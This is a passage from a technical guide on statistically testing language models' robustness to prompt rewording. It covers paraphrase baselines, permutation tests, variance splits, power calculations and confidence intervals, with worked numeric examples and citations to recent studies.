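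This suggests that a tester who controls only for sampling randomness will often attribute general sensitivity to wording to the specific factor being tested. The researchers caution that the two tests differ in more than their baseline. The sampling test used ten sampled answers per prompt and checked whether original and edited runs were distinguishable at all. The paraphrase test used token probabilities or a majority of three answers, and checked whether the edit caused a larger change than the paraphrase, which is a more demanding criterion. The researchers do not estimate how much each difference contributed to the drop from 14 to 2. A cleaner test would also run every paraphrase ten times and compare the same statistic for both kinds of edit.

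The paraphrase comparison can also miss real effects if the paraphrases change the meaning. In a medical case, a small change in wording may make the patient seem less reliable or suggest a different diagnosis. The baseline then includes the effects of changed content, so a targeted edit must have a larger effect to be detected.

### An effect can be small but consistent

To check that their approach does not explain away every effect, Yang and colleagues applied it to a known gender bias. They gave two Qwen3 models 4,472 short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. For the larger model, gender swaps changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did. A regression that took account of direction found a clear pattern, with swaps to female lowering the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.49 on average. (The log-odds of a probability p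 are ln(p/(1 − p)).)

A shift of that size would lower a probability of 0.50 to about 0.38. The bias was highly consistent, but it rarely changed an answer on this task because the model usually gave one answer a probability close to 1. At log-odds of 10, for instance, the probability of "professor" stays above 0.999 after the shift.

Direction matters because two edits can change the same number of answers in different ways. A paraphrase might move 50 patients from "urgent" to "not urgent" and 50 the other way, while a gender swap moves 90 one way and 10 the other. Both edits flip 100 answers, so comparing flip rates would show no gender effect.

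The same concern applies to the researchers' reanalysis of DiscrimEval, a benchmark of decisions about people with different demographic profiles. On the larger Llama model, changing the profile from White to Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00 over 70 scenarios, which would raise a probability of 0.50 to 0.73. None of the 14 demographic changes exceeded the paraphrase baseline on any of the five measures. But those measures don't capture whether answers move towards "yes" or "no". Paraphrases that raised the log-odds by 1.5 in half the scenarios and lowered them by 1.5 in the other half would count as a larger change than the demographic one, even though their average effect would be zero. The result is good evidence that the demographic changes had no larger effects than paraphrasing, but it doesn't show whether those effects were more consistent in direction.

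### Testing for a consistent direction across wordings

To test the direction of an effect, one can repeat the same comparison under many wordings and check whether the effect keeps its sign. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, developed such a test for generative surveys, in which a language model simulates many consumers answering questions about products. They asked simulated shoppers whether they would buy sneakers or boots, phrased each message in several ways, and ran every combination repeatedly.

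Analysts often use the *sign test* for such data. It counts how many shoppers lean towards each product and calculates how often fair coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also considers how strongly each shopper leans. Both tests treat the shoppers as independent, but all the shoppers read the same wordings. If one set of phrases happens to be more appealing, it moves many shoppers in the same direction. If 40 of 50 shoppers lean towards one product for this reason alone, the sign test gives a p-value of about 0.00002, even though the split comes only from the chance choice of a few phrases.

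Helm and Priebe measured false positives by splitting wordings of the sneaker message into two groups and comparing the groups as if they described different products. The table shows the share of tests that wrongly found a preference at the 0.05 level, with ten wordings in each group and five runs per combination.

| Model | Sign test, 10 shoppers | Sign test, 50 shoppers | Permutation test, 50 shoppers |
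|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| Ministral 14B | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

Adding shoppers makes the sign test worse because the test assumes that chance differences shrink as the number of shoppers grows, but chance differences due to the choice of wordings do not shrink. In other settings, the rates for the sign and Wilcoxon tests exceeded 80%.

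The permutation test in the last column treats wordings as the independent units. For each wording, the tester averages the difference between the two messages over all shoppers and runs. The test statistic is the mean of these per-wording differences. If the messages have the same effect, each per-wording difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The tester therefore flips the signs at random many times and counts how often the resulting mean is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

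To apply this to a robustness test, a tester can replace the shoppers with medical questions and the two products with the original and swapped gender. In an invented example, six wordings give changes of 6, 4, 5, −1, 3 and 7 points, an average of 4. Of the 64 possible sign patterns, 4 give an average at least that far from zero, so the p-value is 4/64, or about 0.06. If the fourth wording had given +1, only 2 patterns would qualify and the p-value would be about 0.03.

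The number of wordings sets the smallest possible p-value, however many questions and runs there are. Five wordings give 32 sign patterns, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, and an exact test cannot reject at the 0.05 level. Helm and Priebe report rejections with five wordings, but their printed procedure samples sign patterns without counting the observed one, which can by chance give a p-value below the true minimum. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) avoids this in a similar test by listing every pattern for up to 20 differences and including the observed pattern when it samples.

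The mathematical model in the survey paper also differs from its experiment. As printed, the model gives both messages the same shift for each wording, so the shift would cancel when the messages have the same effect, and the sign test would be valid. In the experiment, the two groups used different wordings, so the shifts did not cancel. A robustness tester can remove much of the wording effect from each difference by putting the original and the perturbation into the same set of wordings. Wordings should still be the units of the test, since the perturbation may have a different effect in each.

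Helm and Priebe advise using the budget for more wordings before more runs. With 50 shoppers, the power for Ministral 14B was 49% with 5 wordings and 20 runs, but 100% with 20 wordings and 5 runs. The 0.0625 limit probably exaggerates this gain. The sign-flip test averages over all wordings, which reduces the effect of noise in the individual estimates. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm, however, needed many more runs than rewordings, because the composite test depends on the single closest rewording and so needs every estimate to be precise.

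### Which baseline fits which claim

The right comparison depends on what the tester wants to claim.

| Claim | Comparison |
|---|---|
| The model reacts more to gender than to other changes in wording | Rewordings of the same length, on the same questions |
| Swapping gender pushes answers in one direction | The same swap in many wordings, with a sign-flip test |
| Rewording a question does not change the model's answers | Repeated runs of the original question |
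| Users who make this particular edit get the same answers | Repeated runs of the original question |

To test the third claim, the tester should compare each rewording with repeated runs of the original, not with other rewordings. If different wordings of a question give "yes" rates anywhere from 0.50 to 0.90, any one of them looks normal compared with the others, so a test with a rewording baseline would find nothing wrong with a very fragile model.

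*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) makes this kind of comparison. A language model rewrote 285 prompts, and 262 of the rewrites passed a check that their meaning was unchanged. The researchers ran each rewrite four times on four models and compared the results with the existing answers to the originals. All eight confidence intervals for the average change included zero. The paper rightly limits its conclusion to the rewrites it tested. Opposite changes on individual prompts could cancel out in those averages, and an interval that includes zero may also include a change large enough to matter. Equivalence margins address this second problem.

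Rewordings sometimes have large effects. *AlienBench* (2026), a benchmark of novelty, asks models to imagine a creature on an alien planet. Mistral Large 4's mean score was 5.16 with the standard prompt and ranged from 5.27 to 7.97 across five rewordings, each run ten times. Results from the standard prompt alone would therefore probably understate how the model performs under other wordings. One rewording said that the creature "evolved" on the planet, which arguably adds information, so it is debatable which changes are harmless.

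A model can also look worse on a test for a specific factor because it is more robust in general. In the MedQA experiment, the larger DeepSeek model showed a significant gender effect and the smaller one did not, yet the larger model changed its answers half as often, both after gender edits and after rewording. A hospital choosing between them on the significance results alone would pick the model whose answers change more when the patient's gender is changed. A tester should therefore report the raw change from the targeted edit as well as the comparison with rewording.

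Running the original, several rewordings and the targeted edit lets a tester assess both kinds of claim. In an invented example, the original has a "yes" rate of 0.80, the rewordings range from 0.70 to 0.90, and a gender swap gives 0.72. With 500 runs of each prompt, the difference between 0.80 and 0.72 has a p-value of about 0.003, so the swap did change the output distribution. But 0.72 is within the range of the rewordings, so this single comparison is not evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender. The tester could then repeat the swap in each of the other wordings. If it lowered the "yes" rate in all ten wordings tested, the sign-flip test would give a p-value of 2/1,024, or about 0.002. This would be good evidence of a consistent gender effect, even though rewording can change the rate more.

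## Dividing variance among prompts, wordings and repeated runs

A robustness claim usually covers a whole test set rather than one prompt. A tester might put 100 questions to a model, phrase each in several ways and run each phrasing several times. The scores vary because some questions are harder, the model handles some wordings of a question better than others, and runs of the same wording differ by chance. To measure sensitivity to wording, the tester has to separate the effect of wording from the effects of difficulty and chance.

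### Splitting the variance

Call each question an *item*, and let Y be the score of one run, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The *law of total variance* states that the variance of a quantity equals the variance of its group averages plus the average variance within the groups. The appendix of *Brittlebench* applies the law twice, which gives

Var(Y) = V_item + V_wording + V_run.

V_item is the variance of the items' true pass rates, each averaged over wordings. V_wording is the variance in true pass rate among wordings of the same item, averaged over items. V_run is the variance between runs of the same wording, averaged over wordings. For a wording with pass rate p, the run variance is p(1 − p), which is half the probability that two of its runs disagree.

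An invented example has two items with two wordings each.

| Item | Pass rate, first wording | Pass rate, second wording | Item average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The item averages are each 0.25 from the overall mean of 0.55, so V_item is 0.25², or 0.0625. Item A's wordings are each 0.1 from their average and item B's are 0.2 from theirs, so V_wording is (0.01 + 0.04)/2 = 0.025. The four run variances are 0.09, 0.21, 0.25 and 0.09, so V_run is their average, 0.16. The three parts add up to 0.2475, the variance of a right-or-wrong score with a mean of 0.55 (0.55 × 0.45). Wording accounts for 10% of the variance and runs for 65%.

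The variance split is meaningful only if all the wordings of an item test the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires wordings to share the same task, benchmark content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method. In *Brittlebench*, when researchers split words in programming problems, models copied the stray spaces into their code, which then failed to run even though its logic was sound. The resulting loss of accuracy reflects damaged content as well as sensitivity to phrasing.

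### Estimating each part

In a *nested* design, each item has its own wordings and each wording has its own runs. With n items, J wordings per item and K runs per wording, the tester first estimates the variance among runs of the same wording, then among wordings of the same item, and finally among items.

1. Calculate the variance of the K scores for each wording, dividing by K − 1, and average the results. This estimates V_run.
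2. Calculate the variance of the J wording averages for each item, dividing by J − 1, and average the results. Subtract V_run/K to get V_wording.
3. Calculate the variance of the n item averages, dividing by n − 1. Subtract V_wording/J and V_run/(JK) to get V_item.

The subtractions are necessary because an average of a few runs still contains chance error. The observed variance of wording averages is, on average,

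V_wording + V_run/K.

Suppose ten equivalent wordings of a question each have a true pass rate of 0.7, and the tester runs each one ten times. The variance of a single run is 0.21, so chance alone gives the ten averages a variance of 0.021 and a standard deviation of 0.145. By the normal approximation, the lowest average would typically be about 0.48 and the highest about 0.92. A tester who looked only at the averages might report that rewording moves the pass rate by 44 percentage points. Even with 100 runs of each wording, the averages would typically range from about 0.63 to 0.77.

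If the ten averages had a standard deviation of 0.18 instead, the observed variance would be 0.0324. Subtracting the run variance divided by ten, about 0.0197, leaves 0.0127, so the true pass rates would have an estimated standard deviation of about 0.11. This estimate is rough. Ten equivalent wordings would produce averages with a standard deviation of at least 0.18 in about 13% of experiments, so a result like this from one item is weak evidence of a wording effect. Averaging such estimates over many items gives a more precise result, as with excess disagreement.

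### When each wording gets only one run

With one run per wording, the tester cannot estimate V_run and attributes all of it to wording. In the two-item example, wording would appear to explain 75% of the variance instead of 10%. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) criticize much research on prompts for this error. They compare it to a known error in experimental psychology, where researchers treat a random sample of stimuli as if it were the full set.

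The same problem affects free text. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) converts outputs to embeddings and splits their total variance into a part between paraphrases and a part within them. The share between paraphrases is called the *prompt sensitivity ratio*. The paper also compares ways to divide a fixed budget of six samples, from one paraphrase with six runs to six paraphrases with one run each. The aim was to predict whether an answer is correct, and a single run of each paraphrase may be enough for that, but it is not enough to measure sensitivity. If paraphrasing has no effect and the tester doesn't correct for run variance, six samples give a ratio of about 0.2 with two paraphrases, 0.4 with three and 1 with six.

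### *Brittlebench*: an upper bound

*Brittlebench* runs each combination of item and perturbation once and assumes that run variance is negligible because decoding is approximately deterministic. Any remaining run variance, particularly for models behind a hosted service, is counted in the prompt component, so the paper calls that component an upper bound. The prompt component accounts for roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models tested and for over 25% in the commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

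This bound is looser when decoding is more random. At an accuracy of 75%, a prompt share of one half means that two versions of the same item get different grades about 19% of the time. Rane's restarts of a small model at temperature zero, described earlier, changed only 1.38% of grades. If the open-weight models in *Brittlebench* were about as stable, rounding and similar causes would explain little of their prompt component. But Rane used a different set of test items, and run variance would be much larger in any model that samples its answers.

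Most of the prompt component comes from individual answers changing from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and these changes largely cancel out in average accuracy. Without worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3 4B's average accuracy over six multiple-choice benchmarks had a standard deviation of only about 2.9 points across the 15 perturbations. Shifts of that size account for less than 1% of the total variance, but the prompt component for this model was about as large as the item component or larger.

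A share is also a poor measure of absolute sensitivity. If V_wording stays at 0.02 and V_item falls from 0.10 to 0.02, wording's share of their sum rises from 17% to 50%, even though the model is no more sensitive to wording. The prompt component made up more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA. The researchers attribute this to saturation, meaning that many models have become similarly competent at these tasks. Guessing could produce the same pattern, because a model that does not know which option is right may switch its choice after any small disturbance. A tester should therefore report the variances as well as the shares.

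### Creative tasks: different instructions or different wordings?

Haase and colleagues measured run variance directly. They gave 12 models ten prompts asking for uses of a plastic bottle and ran each combination 100 times, for 12,000 responses. An automated scorer rated the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5, and the number of valid ideas measured fluency. The models ran at their providers' default settings.

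| Source of variance | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Prompt effects that differ between models | 12.07% | 10.83% |
| Repeated runs | 10.56% | 33.70% |

(The 10.83% is the remainder after subtracting the other three fluency shares from 100%.)

A robustness tester usually studies one model at a time, so the second row does not apply. Of the remaining variance, prompts explain about 82% for originality but only 31% for fluency (the number of ideas), including prompt effects that differ between models. One run per prompt would therefore show reasonably well how prompts affect originality in this task, but differences in fluency would be mostly due to chance.

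The 36.43% includes the effect of different instructions, so it does not measure sensitivity to harmless rewording alone. Five of the ten prompts used different strategies, such as telling the model "You are the most creative person on the planet" or asking it to avoid generic ideas. These are different requests, so a good model should respond to them differently. Of the other five, one was a plain baseline and four made minor changes to phrasing, format, order and spelling. The originality scores for those four were similar to the baseline's, but the format change reduced the number of ideas. It banned titles and colons, which many models use by default, so even a minor change can add a constraint.

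The published confidence intervals are narrow (35.82% to 37.14% for the prompt share of originality) because they come from resampling runs while keeping the same ten prompts and 12 models. They measure how much the shares would vary with new runs, but not with new prompts. If the ten prompts were chosen at random and their effects were normally distributed, the 95% interval for the prompt variance would run from about half the estimate to more than three times it. The study also used only one item, so it cannot show whether the shares would be similar for another object or task.

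### Measuring both parts under the same settings

The variance components add up only if they describe the same output distribution. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked 12 models ten questions from surveys of cultural values. For the open-weight models, they measured run variation with ten random seeds at temperature 1.0 and wording variation with 30 system prompts at temperature 0. The system prompts differed in tone and in how they described the respondent.

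This design can overstate the effect of wording. Suppose that, at temperature 1, half the wordings of a yes-or-no question produce "yes" with probability 0.55 and the other half with probability 0.45. The wording variance is then 0.0025 and the run variance is 0.2475. At temperature 0, the first half always produce "yes" and the second half always produce "no", so the wording variance is 0.25 and the run variance is zero. Adding the run variance from temperature 1 to the wording variance from temperature 0 gives 0.4975, nearly twice the largest variance that a yes-or-no answer can have. The design can also understate the effect, because greedy decoding can hide real differences between wordings, as described earlier.

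Nguyen and Ahmad report 4,800 query configurations in total, which matches one run for each of the 30 wordings and ten runs of the repeated prompt. They ran the commercial model GPT-4o at its default temperature throughout, so its variation across wordings also includes variation between runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, also a commercial model, they recorded no variation between runs on any question and treat that zero as a lower bound.

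Their *noise-to-signal ratio* adds the standard deviation across runs to the standard deviation across wordings and divides the sum by the standard deviation between models. The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question. For GPT-4o, which exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions, the sum counts run variation twice. Adding standard deviations also gives a larger total than adding variances and taking the square root. If the standard deviations across runs and wordings are both 0.6 and the standard deviation between models is 1, the ratio is 1.2 instead of 0.85. Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge this and chose the sum as a conservative upper bound on noise. The study still gives good reason to doubt precise claims about a model's cultural position, but the count of 49 would probably be lower with a consistent decomposition.

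### The standard error of an average score

Once the parts are known, they determine how precise an average score is. Miller treats the n items as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. If Var(x) is the variance of the items' true pass rates, E[σ²] is the average run variance, and each item has K runs, the standard error of the average score is

SE = √[(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K)/n].

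Increasing n reduces both terms, but increasing K reduces only the second. Miller therefore advises choosing K large enough that E[σ²]/K is much smaller than Var(x), since further runs then have little effect. In the earlier example of evenly spread pass rates, two runs cut the variance of the average score by a third compared with one run, and four runs cut it by half.

If each item also has J wordings, the variance of the average becomes

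V_item/n + V_wording/(nJ) + V_run/(nJK).

For a fixed number of runs per item, wording and chance add the least variance to an item's average when every run uses a new wording. In the two-item example, 12 runs of one wording add 0.025 + 0.16/12 = 0.038, while one run of each of 12 wordings adds (0.025 + 0.16)/12 = 0.015. However, a single run per wording cannot separate the effect of wording from chance. A tester who needs both a precise average and this separation can run each wording twice.

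The formula assumes that every item has its own wordings. If all the items use the same ten templates, adding items does not average out the templates' effects, just as adding shoppers did not help in Helm and Priebe's survey experiment. If the template effects have a standard deviation of 3 points, ten templates leave a standard error of about 0.9 points for claims about templates in general, however many items there are. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* treats temperature, model and scoring method as fixed choices, whose effects also do not shrink as a tester adds data within one design. It recommends reporting how the result changes when these choices change.

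### How many independent observations?

Miller warns against pooling all K × n answers as if they were independent, because several answers to one item share its difficulty. The *intraclass correlation* ρ measures how much they share. It is the variance between items divided by the total variance of a single run. With K runs of each item, the *effective sample size*, which is the number of independent observations that would give the same precision, is

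nK/[1 + (K − 1)ρ].

For 50 prompts with 20 runs each and ρ = 0.5, the denominator is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. The 1,000 runs therefore carry as much information about prompts in general as about 95 independent observations (1,000/10.5). The table shows the equivalent number of independent observations for other designs with the same correlation.

| Prompts | Runs of each | Total runs | Effective sample size |
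|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 5 | 250 | 83 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 95 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 333 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With 50 prompts, the effective sample size cannot exceed 50/ρ, or 100, so going from 5 runs to 20 quadruples the number of answers but adds little precision. If the average pass rate is 0.5, the correct standard error for 50 prompts with 20 runs each is 5.1 points. Treating all 1,000 answers as independent would give 1.6 points, making the confidence interval less than a third of its proper width.

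The correlation between repeated runs on the same problem may be higher than 0.5 in some tests. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured correlations from 0.59 to 0.95, depending on the model, on a benchmark of programming problems. With 20 runs on each of 50 problems, the 1,000 runs provide about as much information as 82 independent observations if the correlation is 0.59, and only about 52 if it is 0.95.

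The small effective sample size applies only to claims about prompts in general. If the tester cares only about these 50 prompts, for example because they are the 50 questions on a clinic's intake form, differences between prompts add no uncertainty to their average, and its standard error is about 1.1 points.

### Items that belong together

Items can also share a source of variation with each other. A reading test may ask several questions about one passage, and a multilingual test may include the same question in ten languages. Miller handles such groups, or *clusters*, with the formula

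SE_clustered = √[SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)],

where s_ic is the score on item i in cluster c, s̄ is the average score, and SE is the usual standard error for independent items. The sum multiplies the deviations of every pair of items in the same cluster. If an unusually hard passage lowers several scores together, the products are positive and the standard error grows. If items in a cluster are no more alike than any others, the products roughly cancel.

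The correction for clustering can be large. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points for an Anthropic model with the correction and 0.44 without it. The 9,622 questions therefore give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the correction was only 10%.

A robustness tester can treat the wordings and runs of one item as a cluster. When every item has the same number of each, this amounts to averaging each item's scores and calculating the standard error from those averages. If the items come in groups, the tester should cluster by group.

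### Comparing two wordings on the same items

Repeated runs help more when the tester compares an original prompt with a perturbed one on the same items, because subtracting the two scores for each item removes the effect of that item's difficulty. The remaining variance comes from the runs and from any differences in how the perturbation affects each item. Suppose the 50 prompts above have the same correlation and average pass rate, and a perturbation lowers every pass rate by the same small amount. With 20 runs of each version, the average change has a standard error of about 1.6 points, compared with 5.1 for the average score. With one run of each version, the standard error of the change would be about 7 points.

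Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a similar pattern when comparing different models on the same questions. Across many benchmarks, repeated runs typically contributed more variance to the score differences than the choice of questions did. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the standard error of the difference between two models with about 50% accuracy was around 6 points without pairing or averaging. Pairing alone reduced it to about 4 points, and pairing with averaging over many runs reduced it to between 1 and 2. One model's results on two wordings should usually be more alike than two models' results, so the benefit for robustness tests may be larger, though it depends on how unevenly the perturbation affects the items.

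### Choosing the number of wordings

*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) presents a four-step method for deciding how many wordings an evaluation needs. It defines an evaluation as reliable if, with probability above 1 − δ, the mean and variance of its scores are both within ε of their values over all meaning-preserving versions of the test.

1. Set ε and δ. They propose 0.01 (one percentage point of accuracy) and 0.1.
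2. Define the variations that should preserve meaning, such as the phrasing of the instructions, the labels on answer options and the order of examples.
3. Score a fairly cheap reference model on N = 100 random versions of the test. Take many subsets of n versions and measure how far each subset's result is from the result for all 100. Find the smallest n for which the 95th percentile of this gap is at most ε.
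4. Score every model of interest on that many random versions, and report the spread of scores as well as the middle.

Across five models and three benchmarks, the number of versions needed varied by both model and benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B needed at least as many as the larger Llama 3.3 70B, which suggests that the number found with a smaller model can be enough for a larger one. Other pairs of models may behave differently.

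If accuracy varies between versions with a standard deviation of 3 points, keeping the error of the average within 1 point 95% of the time takes roughly (1.96 × 3)², or 35, versions. The published method would give a lower number, about 26, because it draws its subsets from the same 100 versions that serve as the reference. As the subset size approaches 100, the gap between the subset's average and the reference average shrinks to zero, whatever the true error is. The two estimates differ more for a fragile model. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the published method would give about 80 versions, while the first calculation gives about 385. A result close to the size of the reference set is therefore a sign that the set is too small.

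The margin of 0.01 is also too wide for estimating the variance. With accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 3 percentage points is a variance of 0.0009, so even an estimate of zero would be within the margin. A tester who wants to know how much accuracy varies between wordings needs a separate, much smaller margin for the variance.

The method also does not separate the effect of wording from chance. Lior and colleagues leave the effect of the decoding strategy to future work and report only an initial comparison of greedy and sampled outputs from GPT-4o. Suppose a test has 200 items with an average run variance of 0.16, and the wording has no effect. Run noise alone gives the average accuracy a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and the simple calculation gives about 31 as the number of versions needed. Scoring a few versions several times would show how much of the spread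 comes from repeated runs.

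## How many runs are needed to detect a change

The number of runs needed depends mostly on the size of the change. For one yes-or-no prompt, about 59 runs of each version will usually detect a rise in the probability of "yes" from 0.70 to 0.90. Detecting a rise from 0.70 to 0.75 takes about 1,248 runs of each version.

### The formula for one prompt

Suppose a tester runs each version of a prompt n times, and the true probabilities of "yes" are p₁ and p₂. The difference between the two observed shares has a standard error of

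SE = √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n}.

At a two-sided significance level of 0.05, the test reports a change when the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The observed difference varies around the true change d, and 80% of the time it is larger than d − 0.84 SE. The power is therefore 80% when d − 0.84 SE equals 1.96 SE. Solving for n gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)².

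The number of runs needed per version is about 7.85 times the sum of the two versions' run variances, divided by the square of the change to be detected. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for comparing two groups of students. Detecting a rise from 0.70 to 0.80 takes 7.85 × 0.37/0.01, or 291 runs per version after rounding up.

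| "Yes" before | "Yes" after | 80% power | 90% power | 80% power at a significance level of 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 12 | 16 | 23 |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 59 | 79 | 113 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 291 | 389 | 553 |
| 0.70 | 0.75 | 1,248 | 1,671 | 2,376 |

Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018) point out in *Statistical primer* that halving the difference roughly quadruples the required sample. Their slightly different formula uses the average of the two probabilities in part of the calculation and raises the 80% figures for the last three rows to 62, 294 and 1,251.

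The number of runs needed also depends on how close the probabilities are to one half, where answers vary most. Detecting a fall from 0.70 to 0.50 takes 91 runs per version, compared with 59 for a rise from 0.70 to 0.90.

The usual target of 80% power is a convention that Naqvi and colleagues trace to the statistician Jacob Cohen, who treated a false positive as about four times as serious as a missed effect. Someone checking a medical chatbot for fragility may think a missed change is worse, and should then choose a higher power.

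There is no such simple formula for longer texts, because power depends on the measure and on how the outputs vary. The median power of 77.4% that Gao and colleagues measured applies only to their test and their altered models.

### Very small samples

The formula uses a normal approximation, which is poor when there are few runs. For a change from 0.25 to 0.75, it gives 12 runs per version, but Fisher's exact test has only about 61% power with 12 runs and needs 18 to exceed 80%. A common correction, given in *Hypothesis testing and sample size considerations for the test-negative design*, adds roughly 2/d runs to each version. This adds about 10 runs for a 20-point change and about 40 for a 5-point change, for which the formula gives 1,248.

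With three runs per version, the minimum p-value of 0.10 given earlier (2 of 20 labellings) applies to any statistic that stays the same when the two groups are swapped, such as excess disagreement. A signed statistic, such as the perturbed average minus the original average, can reach 0.05 (1 of 20) because swapping the groups reverses its sign. Three runs can therefore just reach the 0.05 level, but only if the tester predicted the direction of the change beforehand.

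With four runs per version, the smallest possible p-value is 0.029 for a two-sided test and 0.014 for a one-sided test. With six runs, these fall to 0.002 and 0.001. But a test that can reach significance may still almost never do so. With four runs per version, Fisher's test is significant only if one version gives four "yes" answers and the other gives none. If the true probabilities of "yes" are 0.70 and 0.90, this happens about 0.5% of the time.

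Changes in rare behaviours also take many runs to detect. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer to the original prompt but gives one in 2% of runs after a perturbation. With hundreds of runs per version, Fisher's test shows a significant difference only if the perturbed prompt produces at least six harmful answers. It takes about 395 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of seeing at least six.

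### Testing many perturbations

A tester who tries many perturbations needs a stricter significance level, because every extra test is another chance for a false positive. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the level by the number of tests, so with 20 perturbations and an overall level of 0.05, a result is significant only if its p-value is at most 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5%, even if the tests are dependent.

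Rauba and colleagues suggest this correction as a default and show how to offset the lost power with more runs. The stricter significance level replaces 1.96 in the formula with 3.02, which raises the number of runs needed to detect a 10-point change from 291 to 553. The number grows slowly as more perturbations are tested, reaching 692 for 100 perturbations.

All 20 perturbations can share one set of original runs. With 553 runs of each version, the experiment takes 21 × 553, or 11,613, runs. Since every comparison uses the original runs, it is more efficient to collect more of them and fewer of each perturbed version. With 1,400 original runs and 310 of each perturbed version, the power is about the same and the total falls to 7,600.

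A permutation test also needs at least 399 random shuffles to reach a p-value of 0.0025, since the smallest possible p-value with B shuffles is 1/(B + 1). With 399 shuffles, a single one that matches or exceeds the observed difference makes the result non-significant. If the exact p-value is 0.001, this happens about a third of the time. Shuffling takes little compute, so a tester can use 9,999 shuffles instead.

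Some software omits the added 1 and reports a p-value of zero when no shuffle matches the observed difference. Phipson and Smyth consider this most worrying when someone corrects for many tests, because a p-value of zero survives any correction (*Permutation p-values should never be zero*, 2016). With 100 shuffles and no matches, the right value is 1/101, or about 0.01, which does not pass the corrected threshold for 20 tests.

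Bonferroni is strict for a tester screening perturbations to find those worth a closer look. Such a tester can instead control the *false discovery rate*, the average share of false positives among the results declared significant. The best-known method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and declares the k smallest p-values significant.

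Suppose the five smallest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.030, and the rest are above 0.05. The first five Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075, 0.010 and 0.0125, so four results are significant. Only the first is significant under Bonferroni. If about half of the 20 perturbations are significant under Benjamini–Hochberg, the working threshold is about 0.025, and detecting a 10-point change takes roughly 352 runs per version instead of the 553 needed under Bonferroni.

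This method gives a weaker guarantee. A list of 40 significant perturbations may contain two false ones on average, so the method is better suited to screening than to supporting a public claim about one perturbation. The standard proof also assumes that the tests are independent or positively dependent in a specific way. Comparisons that share the same original runs are not independent, since an unusual batch of original outputs affects all of them.

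### Confidence intervals on small test sets

Most published error bars rely on the same normal approximation. By the *central limit theorem*, the average of many independent observations is approximately normally distributed. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that this approximation is a poor basis for intervals when a test has fewer than a few hundred items.

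The standard interval for a share is the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If a model answers "yes" in 20 runs out of 20, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval extends from 100% to 100%, which wrongly suggests certainty. If it answers "yes" in 18 of the 20 runs, the interval extends from 77% to 103%.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 data sets with 3 to 100 observations each and checked how often the intervals computed from them contained the true value. With 100 observations, nominal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. *Bootstrap* intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed data, also missed the true value too often.

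The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval are two recommended replacements for the normal interval around a single share. The Wilson interval adjusts the normal formula so that its limits stay between 0 and 1. The Bayesian interval starts from a *prior*, an assumption about which probabilities are plausible, and updates it with the data. With a uniform prior and s "yes" answers in n runs, the interval is the middle 95% of a Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) distribution. For 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100% and the Bayesian interval from 84% to 99.9%. For 18 out of 20, both run from about 70% to 97%.

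To compare two versions of a prompt, a tester can draw many pairs of values from the two Beta distributions and take the middle 95% of their differences as a Bayesian interval. Suppose the original gives 20 "yes" answers out of 20 and the perturbed version gives 16. The normal interval for the drop in the "yes" rate runs from 2 to 38 points, which appears to show a change. The Bayesian interval runs from barely above 0 to about 38 points, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.11. Fisher's test tends to be too cautious in small samples, so the evidence is best described as borderline.

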